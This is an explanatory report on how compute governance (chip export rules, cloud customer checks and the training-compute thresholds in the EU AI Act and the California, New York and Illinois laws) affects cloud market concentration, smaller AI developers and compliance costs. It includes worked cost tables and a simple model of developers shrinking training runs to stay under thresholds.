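# Economic side-effects of compute governance on cloud markets, smaller developers and innovation

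## What is compute governance, and how does it affect markets?

Compute governance is the use of rules on chips, data centres and training runs to oversee or limit artificial intelligence (AI). Governments usually adopt these rules for safety or national security, but the rules also affect markets. Complying with them costs money, some buyers may no longer get the chips they want, and some business may move to suppliers the rules don't cover. Researchers have measured a few of these side-effects, but many of the other figures are forecasts or come from companies with a stake in the outcome.

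"Compute" here means the computing power used to train or run AI, supplied mainly by specialised chips in data centres. People in the industry use the word loosely. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, noted in a 2023 primer that it can mean the number of calculations a task needs, the hardware alone, or the hardware and software together. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second.

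Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of that period, can perform at most 990 trillion operations per second, and they assume that a developer gets about 30% of that in practice. At that rate, a single H100 would need roughly 2,100 years, and ten thousand of them would need eleven weeks. Training on this scale therefore takes a large building full of expensive chips and a great deal of electricity, which is hard to hide. This is one reason to regulate AI through compute. Another is that chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy. A third is that only a handful of companies can make the best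 chips.

### From designer to renter

The OECD's 2025 study *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* traces the supply chain. Nvidia, for example, designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first used for video games that suit AI because they do many calculations at once. Nvidia has no factory, so it sends each design to a foundry, a plant that makes chips for other companies. For AI chips, the foundry is almost always TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands has brought to market. TSMC or a specialist firm then cuts, packages and tests the chips, and a server maker builds them into racks. A data centre operator installs thousands of these racks and supplies the power, cooling and networking.

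The chip's owner can now earn money from it by using it in-house or renting it out. Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) means renting servers, storage or chips over the internet instead of owning them. The largest sellers are the hyperscalers, a few very large general cloud companies. The narrow definition covers Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the term usually includes Meta too, and sometimes Oracle. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda, are newer, smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

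The developer at the end of the chain may be in another country and never see the hardware. Large firms rent hardware too. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and Anthropic used about 1.2 million, but both own very little of the hardware they use. A rule aimed at cloud providers therefore affects the largest AI developers as well as start-ups.

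### Five kinds of rule

A training-compute threshold is the number of FLOP used in training above which a model's developer has legal duties, such as reporting to a government or testing the model for dangerous abilities. The developer is at the end of the compute supply chain.

Customer checks apply one step earlier, to the cloud provider, which must verify who is renting computing power and sometimes what for. The idea comes from banking, where it is called "know your customer" (KYC).

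Under export licensing, a seller needs a government's permission before shipping certain chips to certain countries or buyers. A foreign company can often get round this by renting the same chips in a data centre elsewhere, so some governments and legislators want licences to cover remote access as well.

Ceilings on compute would go further by forbidding training runs or clusters of chips above a certain size. They exist mainly as proposals. Sastry and colleagues discuss one that would build the limit into the hardware by restricting how many chips can link together.

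Under public provision, the government instead widens access by buying or subsidising compute for users who could not otherwise afford it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, gives as examples the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource, its British counterpart, and India's subsidies for GPUs. Public provision can also have side-effects. The AI Now Institute objected that the US scheme, as first proposed, would have amounted to one or a few contracts with the big cloud companies, so public money meant to spread access would have gone to the firms that already controlled access.

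### How concentrated each layer is

The effect of a rule depends on the market it applies to. A fee that a sole seller can absorb may drive a company out of a market with fifty sellers, and a ban on one supplier has little effect if ten others sell the same thing. So it helps to know how many sellers there are at each step of the supply chain.

No single body measures the whole supply chain. The foundry shares below come from TrendForce, a market-research firm in Taipei, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) and Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* compares chip designers by the computing capacity they shipped, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates who owns the capacity. The usual source for cloud services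 is Synergy Research Group, whose latest figures appear in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026).

| Layer | Leading firms | What the share measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, sole supplier | Extreme-ultraviolet machines, 2025 | OECD |
| Foundries | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | Foundry revenue, second quarter of 2026 | Focus Taiwan; Evertiq |
| Design of GPUs | Nvidia, over 80% | GPUs for AI, 2025 | OECD |
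| Design of all AI chips | Nvidia 65.5%, Google about 22% | Capacity shipped, fourth quarter of 2025 | Voronoi |
| Ownership of AI chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together 71% | Computing capacity, fourth quarter of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Cloud services | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | Spending on cloud infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | Haranas |

The foundry figure understates TSMC's share of the chips relevant to compute governance because it covers chips of every kind, including cheap ones. The OECD cites a 90% share for the most advanced chips. It also cites a 2024 statement by TSMC's leadership that 99% of the world's AI accelerators (chips built or adapted for AI) use the company's technology.

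Nvidia's share depends heavily on whether the count includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. For a small firm that wants to buy hardware, the higher figure, which excludes those chips, is probably the better guide, because the big companies have mostly offered their own chips only through their own clouds, though Google is starting to sell to outside customers. The capacity figures are also rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which uses the same H100-based unit, gives ranges where the top is mostly about twice the bottom. The unit also reflects a chip's rated speed, which can differ from its speed in use.

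Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 61% of world spending on cloud services, according to Synergy. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief of June 2026, cites 74% for the same three companies in 2023. The two figures were counted differently, so they don't show that the share fell by 13 points; Synergy's own figure a year earlier was 62%. Shares can be more uneven within national markets. Studies by competition and communications authorities in France, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, which the OECD collected in its 2025 report, found market shares of 40% to 62% for Amazon, 10% to 35% for Microsoft and 5% to 10% for Google. Those studies date from 2022 and 2023, and they cover cloud computing in general, without separate figures for the rental of AI chips.

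### Concentration or rapid entry?

People who look at these markets come away with two different pictures.

In the first, a few companies control the inputs everyone else needs. During the 2023 chip shortage, when even Microsoft was reportedly rationing access to its hardware, the AI Now Institute called compute "profoundly monopolized at key points in the supply chain" and argued that the cloud giants use their position to lock customers in. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, still rank compute as the most significant bottleneck. Epoch AI's figures show that the five largest owners' share of compute rose from 63% to 71% between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025.

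A second view is that many new providers are entering the market. Copenhagen Economics' *Compute for Gen AI* (2025) found evidence of more than 100 providers of compute for generative AI, several with triple-digit revenue growth, and concluded that intervention might be premature. Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, commissioned and paid for the study. Some of its evidence also comes from other interested parties, including a Google Cloud report that is the source for its figure that 93% of developers and deployers use more than one source of compute. The growth itself is well documented, however. TechInsights' *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase* quotes Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, as saying in late 2025 that GPU rental revenue was growing by over 200% a year. By the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had 2% of world cloud spending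 and SpaceX, which had bought the AI developer xAI, had 3%.

A count of providers is weak evidence of competition unless customers can switch between them, and Copenhagen Economics concedes that it could not establish this. A firm that wants to run a finished model for its users can probably choose among dozens of suppliers, but far fewer can provide ten thousand linked chips for three months. A footnote in the same study cites an outside estimate that the three big clouds might account for nearly 96% of new AI projects on public clouds. Meyers and Bourreau (2025), in *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, take a middle position. They think the hyperscalers win an even larger share of AI developers' business than of ordinary cloud business, but they see room for smaller firms to grow, since these still attract investment and demand is shifting towards lighter work. Amazon and Microsoft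 supported that project too, alongside the French and Belgian telecommunications regulators, Arcep and BIPT.

The two pictures are compatible because they mostly describe different layers. New companies have entered both chip rental and model development. The OECD's 2026 brief counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, against 9 in January 2024. Lithography and advanced manufacturing have seen no comparable entry. The newcomers depend on the same few suppliers as everybody else, and sometimes on investment from those suppliers. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave and agreed to buy, through 2032, any capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell. Dinsdale expects that many of the newcomers will struggle to make a profit and that mergers will follow. A rule that raises cloud providers' costs would thus fall on a group of young companies with thin finances, while a rule on chip sales works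 through one dominant designer and one dominant foundry.

### How a rule produces side-effects

Compute governance affects markets through five main channels. The simplest is the fixed compliance cost, which does not grow with the size of the firm. For example, if a rule obliges every cloud provider to spend $1 million a year on lawyers, software and record-keeping, that equals 10% of revenue for a provider with $10 million in revenue and 0.01% for one with $10 billion. With a 15% profit margin before the rule, the small firm's profit would fall from $1.5 million to $500,000, and the large firm's from $1.5 billion to $1.499 billion. The small firm would have to raise its prices by a tenth to recover the loss, which is hard when a larger competitor has no reason to raise its own. The size of this effect in practice depends on whether the cost really is fixed and whether the rule exempts small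 firms.

A rule can also restrict quantities by limiting how many chips a buyer may have or where a seller may ship them. Who bears the cost depends on whether chips are scarce. New foundries take years to build, so supply responds slowly, and the OECD says demand for AI compute often exceeds supply. When chips are scarce, a chip designer that loses one customer can sell the same chips to another who is waiting, so the excluded buyer bears most of the cost. When chips are plentiful, the seller also loses the revenue.

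Thresholds also create notches, points where a small increase in size causes a sudden jump in cost. A developer has none of the duties until its training run crosses the threshold, and then it has all of them. If those duties cost $1 million, crossing the threshold makes sense only if the extra training is worth more than that. Some developers may stay below the threshold, or rearrange their work so that it appears to be below.

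Legal uncertainty harms companies even before they pay any compliance costs. A company may not know whether a rule covers it, how long a licence will take, or whether the next government will keep the rule. It can hire lawyers, wait, or invest somewhere else. Waiting is especially harmful in this industry because Nvidia, which used to release new GPUs every two to four years, has committed to an annual cycle. A company that spends a year waiting for permission may receive hardware that is already a generation old.

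Finally, business can move to other suppliers. A customer who dislikes the checks at one cloud provider may go to another abroad, or buy its own servers. A country that cannot import chips has a stronger reason to make them. The OECD reports that Huawei had an estimated 28% of China's market for AI accelerators in 2025, against Nvidia's 54%, though it's unclear from that figure alone how much of Huawei's share is due to export controls. Revenue that an American cloud company loses to one in Malaysia is a cost to the American company and perhaps to the United States, but the customer still gets the work done. The loss to the world economy is only the difference in price, quality or convenience, which may be small, although lobbyists' estimates often count the whole lost sale.

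Supporters of compute governance raised several of these problems themselves. Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that compute is a promising thing to regulate, but they also list economic harm and the centralisation of power among the risks of "naïve or poorly scoped" approaches. They put the digital economy at about 10% of US GDP and say it grew so fast largely because nobody needed permission to run a computation. In their example, a threshold for customer checks covers almost nobody when a government sets it, but could cover a sizeable part of the industry as ordinary firms use more compute. They also worry that gathering the most advanced development into a single project would lose the creativity of the market unless many others could build on the results.

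When a government gains more control over who gets compute, large companies have more reason to try regulatory capture, which means bending that control to their own advantage. Records of who is training which models, and where, would also be worth stealing. If they were poorly secured, trade secrets could leak and compliance costs could rise.

The first safeguard they propose is to exclude small-scale and non-AI computing from the rules. By their estimate, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 chips of any kind. This is a fair answer to the fear that governments will regulate laptops, but it is less reassuring about economic cost, because so much money now goes into those few chips and the buildings around them. The OECD's 2026 brief puts the capital spending of the five largest US technology firms at $400 billion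 in 2025, with a forecast of $660 billion for 2026.

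## Which developers do training-compute thresholds catch, and what does compliance cost?

The main laws with training-compute thresholds are the EU's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The state thresholds are ten times the main EU one, and the states reserve their heaviest duties for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. Few small companies use enough compute to reach these thresholds. But the EU also has a much lower threshold, which a start-up can reach for a few hundred thousand dollars.

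### The thresholds in law

The AI Act's lower tier covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. This threshold comes from non-binding Commission guidelines, and there can be exceptions both above and below it. A developer that puts such a model on the EU market must write technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

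The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that this includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can add equally capable models that used less compute. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue that its model is less capable than expected for its compute. If the Commission disagrees, the developer has to evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

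These duties began in August 2025, though models already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for every company with a turnover below €500 million, which is a year and a half of revenue for a start-up with €10 million in sales. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so a start-up would probably never pay that much, but its lawyers and investors still have to consider the possibility.

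In 2026 the European Union amended the Act through its digital omnibus on AI, a regulation meant to simplify compliance. The omnibus postponed the main rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028, and it lets smaller companies file simpler documentation for those systems. Neither change helps a developer whose only concern is a compute threshold. The omnibus did not amend Articles 51 to 55, which contain the 10²⁵ threshold and the duties of model developers.

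The American laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 came first. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the law defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained a model above that threshold, and a "large frontier developer" as one that also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Large frontier developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks.

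New York now works in much the same way. Under the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a frontier developer of any size must publish a short report with each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A large developer must also publish a safety framework, review it every year, summarise its risk assessments, and send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment softened the law by using revenue instead of compute to decide which developers are "large", and by cutting the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and later ones up to $3 million instead of $30 million. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so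 a smaller company that fails to publish its report seems to face no fine under it.

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

| Law | Training compute | Revenue test | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
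| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, by guideline | None | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | The same, plus notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million for the fuller duties | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | January 2026 |
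| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million for the fuller duties | Similar to California's, plus a share of the regulator's costs | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million for the fuller duties | Similar to California's, plus annual independent audits | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |

A developer can't avoid the state laws by moving its offices. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that they apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in practice means every major developer worldwide. But the three laws overlap heavily. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. A company that has written a framework for California can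 presumably reuse most of it in New York, so tripling the cost of complying with one law would overstate the cost of complying with all three.

### What it costs to reach a threshold

The price of computing power gives a rough idea of which developers can cross these thresholds. Suppose an H100 rents for $3 an hour and sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in training, about 40% of its maximum. It then performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. Dividing the threshold by that number gives the chip-hours needed, and multiplying those by $3 gives the rental cost.

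| Threshold | H100 chip-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 69,000 | $210,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 million | $21 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | $208 million |

The costs would be about a third higher with the 30% utilisation that Sastry and colleagues assumed for GPT-4. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet provides one rough check on the method. Epoch AI estimates from benchmark scores that the model took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which works out at $75 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it cost "a few $10M's to train", which is the same order of magnitude but probably somewhat lower.

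A start-up that raised $5 million and spent it all on renting H100s could reach 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. A university group running 64 H100s day and night would need more than twelve years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and 124 years to reach 10²⁶. Neither could realistically cross those thresholds with its own money. The university group would, however, pass 10²³ FLOP in about six and a half weeks.

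The cost of the final training run also excludes salaries, data, failed runs and earlier experiments. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, assume that training models for release takes only 40% of all AI compute in 2025 and 2026, and that the rest goes to research experiments and running finished models. A company that can spend $208 million on one run therefore probably has a much larger total budget, even if it has few customers yet. Some developers that the American laws treat as smaller will have low revenue but large budgets.

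The cost of reaching a fixed threshold also falls as chips improve. In one of the forecasts that Kumar and Manning draw on, each year's new chips do 1.65 times as much work as the previous year's. If chips improved at that rate and rent stayed at $3 per chip per hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $4.6 million after three years instead of $21 million, which an ordinary start-up could afford.

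### How many models and companies are above the line?

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, in a list that ends in mid-2025. Twelve companies made them, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounting for 19. The other nine companies include large ones such as Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance and Huawei, and younger ones such as Inflection AI and France's Mistral. Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶), have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI labels the Claude estimate speculative.

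Many of these numbers are educated guesses, because most developers no longer publish the size of their training runs. Where Epoch AI knew neither the hardware nor the amount of data, it estimated compute from benchmark scores, based on how scores rise with compute in other models. When it tested the method on models whose compute it did know, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In that test, it placed Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, at 1.5 × 10²⁵, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI believes another 22 models are below the threshold but can't rule out that they exceed it. Developers know their own totals, so this is mainly a problem for regulators and researchers who want to check them.

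The number of covered models will grow quickly if present trends continue. In April 2025, about 30 models were above 10²⁵ FLOP and 2 were above 10²⁶, the American threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast that month that by the end of 2028 there will be between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ (median 165) and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶ (median 81). The median forecast for the American threshold is a fortyfold increase in under four years.

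Their method starts from the total supply of compute. They project that the compute used for AI grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year. This is a weighted average of a detailed industry forecast (3.4, with three-quarters of the weight) and the historical growth in training compute (6.3). They allocate 40% of the total to training models that developers release, falling to 30% from 2027. They then divide that share among models of different sizes in the same pattern as in 2017 to 2023, when the largest models used most of the compute. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of all training compute.

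The forecast depends a good deal on how concentrated the industry will be. If the largest run of a year uses half of all training compute, at most two developers can train at that scale, but if it uses 5%, as many as twenty can. Kumar and Manning vary this share across their simulations and expect more developers to join the frontier. Their data leave out models that were not expensive, famous or widely used, which lowers the count. Other factors raise it. Some of the models will be available only in China, outside the reach of these laws, and it is unclear whether the EU's rules cover image and video generators. The laws may also lead some developers to stay below the thresholds.

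Epoch AI projects that the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP will rise from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030, and it warns that the threshold could become hard to operate after a few years. Crowell & Moring give similar figures (a handful now, about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030), but they attribute them to unnamed analysts and may well be repeating Epoch AI's numbers, so these figures shouldn't count as separate evidence.

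Twelve companies made the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, or almost three each. If that ratio held, 165 models would come from about 60 companies, though this is only a rough guess. The number of companies affects the total cost of compliance because each company writes one safety framework however many models it has, but files model reports and EU notifications for each model.

The EU could raise its threshold without new legislation. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted it higher to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who often warns of AI's dangers, also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission hadn't committed to one, although Bertuzzi expected in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*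 (2026) that tens of models would pass the current threshold in the following months. A company planning a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore can't be sure which duties will apply when its model is ready.

### What compliance costs

Some of these costs cannot be measured yet. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and Illinois's audit duty begins in 2028, so any figure for either is a forecast. The EU and California duties already apply, but a measured cost per model could only come from developers' own accounts, and neither law requires them to publish what they spend on compliance.

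People still quote the compliance costs that the European Commission estimated in its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act. The Commission put the cost of meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, at €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A company that had to set up a quality-management system from scratch would pay €193,000 to €330,000 for it. The estimates multiply the hours each task should take by typical wages. They cover high-risk systems, and the Commission's 2021 proposal had no compute threshold, so they give little indication of what it costs to test a model that took $21 million of computing to train.

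Paperwork is likely to cost a very different amount from testing and audits, so it helps to consider them separately. New York's basic report requires very little work. It consists of the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A developer can include all this in the system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model. The EU's technical documentation requires more work, since it covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use, and the developer must keep it up to date for as long as the model is in use. The company should already have most of that information, though. The copyright policy probably needs more outside help, because it requires legal advice and software that recognises when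 a website's owner has refused permission.

The amount of testing required has no natural upper limit, because the EU requires evaluations with "state-of-the-art tools" and the state of the art keeps moving. Cybersecurity is similarly open-ended, particularly as the duty extends to physical infrastructure. But a careful developer would do much of this without any law, and New York's legislature noted in the Act's findings that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. The cost of the law is only what it adds to that work, which could be small for a company with an established safety team and large for one that has to hire its first.

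Audits are the newest compliance cost. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York requires them. The fee will depend on how thorough the audit must be and how many firms are qualified to do it. If only a few firms are qualified in 2028, they'll be able to charge a lot. New York adds a smaller charge by requiring large developers to cover, pro rata, the operating costs of the state office that supervises them. The Act doesn't specify what the office will cost or exactly how to divide the bill.

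Suppose a company hires ten people for testing, documentation and dealing with regulators, at $300,000 each including overheads, or $3 million a year. That would add 14% to the computing bill for a single run at 10²⁵ FLOP, and 1.4% at 10²⁶. For a company just above the $500 million revenue line, it would be 0.6% of revenue. If the real cost is anywhere near this, the American laws will hardly affect the finances of the companies that owe the full duties. The effect of the EU's systemic-risk tier is less certain, because it has no revenue test and can include a company like Mistral or Inflection.

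### Do thresholds spare small companies?

The upper training-compute thresholds mostly exclude smaller developers, because a company that never trains a model above them has no direct obligations. New York also exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research on AI.

The EU's lower tier, by contrast, starts with models that are tiny by current standards and that plenty of start-ups can afford to train. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* describes eight reference models in the guidelines, with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Training each one took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cost $160,000 to $1.4 million at the rents used above.

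Paperwork costs the most relative to computing at the lower tier. If a small developer spent $100,000 on lawyers and documentation for a model that just passed 10²³ FLOP, it would add almost half to the $210,000 computing bill. The same $100,000 would add half a percent at 10²⁵. The $100,000 is again an invented figure, and a company with good records and a simple data set might spend far less. But at the lower tier, a fixed compliance cost could influence whether a small company releases a model in Europe.

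Open-source developers don't have to write the documentation for regulators and downstream companies or appoint an EU representative if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information under a free licence and don't charge for it. They still need the copyright policy and the summary of training content. The exemption doesn't cover start-ups that want to earn money directly from their models, or open models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

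Many more companies adapt an existing model than train one from scratch, usually by fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of specialised data. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company takes on a developer's duties only if its own training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third would cost about $26 million in chip rental. Ordinary fine-tuning costs far less. For a model that took just over 10²³ FLOP, a third would cost about $70,000, so a company that fine-tunes a small model intensively could exceed the threshold.

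A company that modifies a general-purpose AI model using more than a third of the original training compute has to document only its own changes, which limits the expense. Models with systemic risk are the exception. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that modifies one of those beyond the one-third mark takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification. Few small companies will ever use enough compute for this to happen.

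New York's text is less clear for fine-tuners. It counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning when it measures a model's compute, so a lightly modified version of a model above 10²⁶ operations is also above the threshold. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model. On the most natural reading, a start-up that added one percent to somebody else's run isn't a frontier developer, though the state office could use its rulemaking power to settle the question.

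Small companies may also pay indirectly, as customers of the large developers, though the short-run effect on prices should be slight. A fixed compliance cost doesn't make each query more expensive to serve, so the developer has no new reason to charge more. Even if a developer with $500 million in revenue passed on the whole $3 million from the example above, prices would rise by 0.6%. Prices could rise more over time if the cost kept competitors out. Researchers have looked for this effect in the case of privacy law.

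A developer's duties can also pass to a company that builds on its model. According to PPC Land, the EU guidelines hold the original developer responsible for a model unless it has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU. If it has, a European start-up that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes responsible instead, and must document a model it didn't train and may not have enough information about. The start-up would probably pick another model, so the main effect on it is a narrower choice. Ordinarily, the developer hasn't excluded the EU, and the rules help the start-up by making the developer supply technical information that a small customer might not have the bargaining power to get.

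Supporters of regulation argue that such duties cost too little to justify delay. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish rules that limit what developers may do from process duties such as registering models, documenting them and reporting incidents. They think process duties have little downside, since developers can keep working and governments get information they would otherwise lack. They also object to requiring strong evidence before any regulation, because these duties would often produce the missing evidence.

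This argument is convincing for registration and for something like New York's basic report, which an employee could fill in within a day. It is less convincing for other procedural requirements, such as the independent third-party risk assessments that the same paper proposes, which cost much more than registration and can delay a release. The argument is also stronger at 10²⁶ FLOP than at 10²³, where even moderate paperwork is expensive relative to the model. From 2028 New York's office must publish an annual report on safety incidents and recommend changes to the law, but the Act doesn't require it to ask developers what compliance has cost them.

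## Do thresholds change what developers build?

A developer whose planned training run is just above a threshold can either pay the compliance cost or train a slightly smaller model. If many choose the smaller model, models will cluster just below the threshold, which economists call bunching. The best evidence that firms respond to thresholds comes from French labour law, though economists dispute how much of the response is real. The published data on AI are too sparse to show whether thresholds have this effect.

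### Which developers would stop at the line?

Suppose a training run that uses C units of compute, each 10²⁴ FLOP, is worth a·ln(C) million dollars to its developer, where a is larger for developers that can earn more from a good model. Returns diminish because value rises with the natural logarithm (ln) of compute, so going from 5 units to 10 adds as much value as going from 10 to 20. Each unit costs $2 million, roughly the price of renting H100s at $3 an hour.

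Without a rule, the developer's profit is a·ln(C) − 2C. Extra compute adds value at a rate of a/C per unit and costs 2 per unit, so profit is highest when a/C = 2. The developer's preferred run, C*, is therefore a/2. A developer with a = 24 would use 12 units, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Now suppose that any run above 10²⁵ FLOP (10 units) brings a fixed compliance cost of $1 million. By stopping at the line, the developer gives up a·ln(C*/10) in value, which is the same as 2C*·ln(C*/10), and saves 2(C* − 10) on compute. It does better to stop if

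2C*·ln(C*/10) − 2(C* − 10) < 1

The left side is zero when the preferred run is exactly 10 units. It rises slowly at first, then faster, and reaches 1 at about 13.3 units.

| Preferred run | Value lost by stopping | Compute saved | Net loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $4.38 million | $4.00 million | $0.38 million | Stops |
| 1.33 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $7.59 million | $6.60 million | $0.99 million | Almost indifferent |
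| 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $12.16 million | $10.00 million | $2.16 million | Crosses |

So developers whose preferred run is between 1.0 and about 1.33 × 10²⁵ FLOP cut back to the threshold, and those that want a larger run exceed it. These figures are illustrative, and real returns to compute may not follow a logarithm. But the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact numbers, because a notch mostly affects developers whose preferred run is just above it, who lose little by cutting back.

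The width of the affected range depends on how large the compliance cost is compared with the computing bill at the line. The same formula gives these results for other invented costs:

| Threshold | Computing bill at the line | Compliance cost | Preferred runs that stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | $200,000 | $100,000 | 1.0 to 2.2 × 10²³ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $20 million | $100,000 | 1.0 to 1.10 × 10²⁵ |
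| 10²⁵ FLOP | $20 million | $1 million | 1.0 to 1.33 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $20 million | $3 million | 1.0 to 1.60 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $200 million | $1 million | 1.0 to 1.10 × 10²⁶ |

Relative to its threshold, the EU's lower tier has the widest range of training runs that developers might shrink to avoid the rules. At 10²³ FLOP, a developer could halve its run to avoid $100,000 of paperwork, while at 10²⁵ FLOP the same cost would matter only to developers whose runs are within 10% of the threshold.

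A developer that stops below the threshold loses at most the compliance cost, because it could have paid that instead. If the training runs developers would have preferred were spread evenly across the range in the main example, the average loss would be about $340,000. Customers could lose more in total if many of them would have valued the better model above its price.

This kind of notch will hardly affect the largest developers. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). A developer whose runs grow at that pace goes from 1.0 to 1.33 × 10²⁵ FLOP in eleven weeks, so its next model will probably be far above the range. The choice matters mainly to companies that have between $20 million and $27 million for a single run and no prospect of much more.

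The EU's exceptions also give developers less reason to stop just short of 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that does so may still face the systemic-risk duties, and one that crosses the threshold has some chance of arguing that they shouldn't apply.

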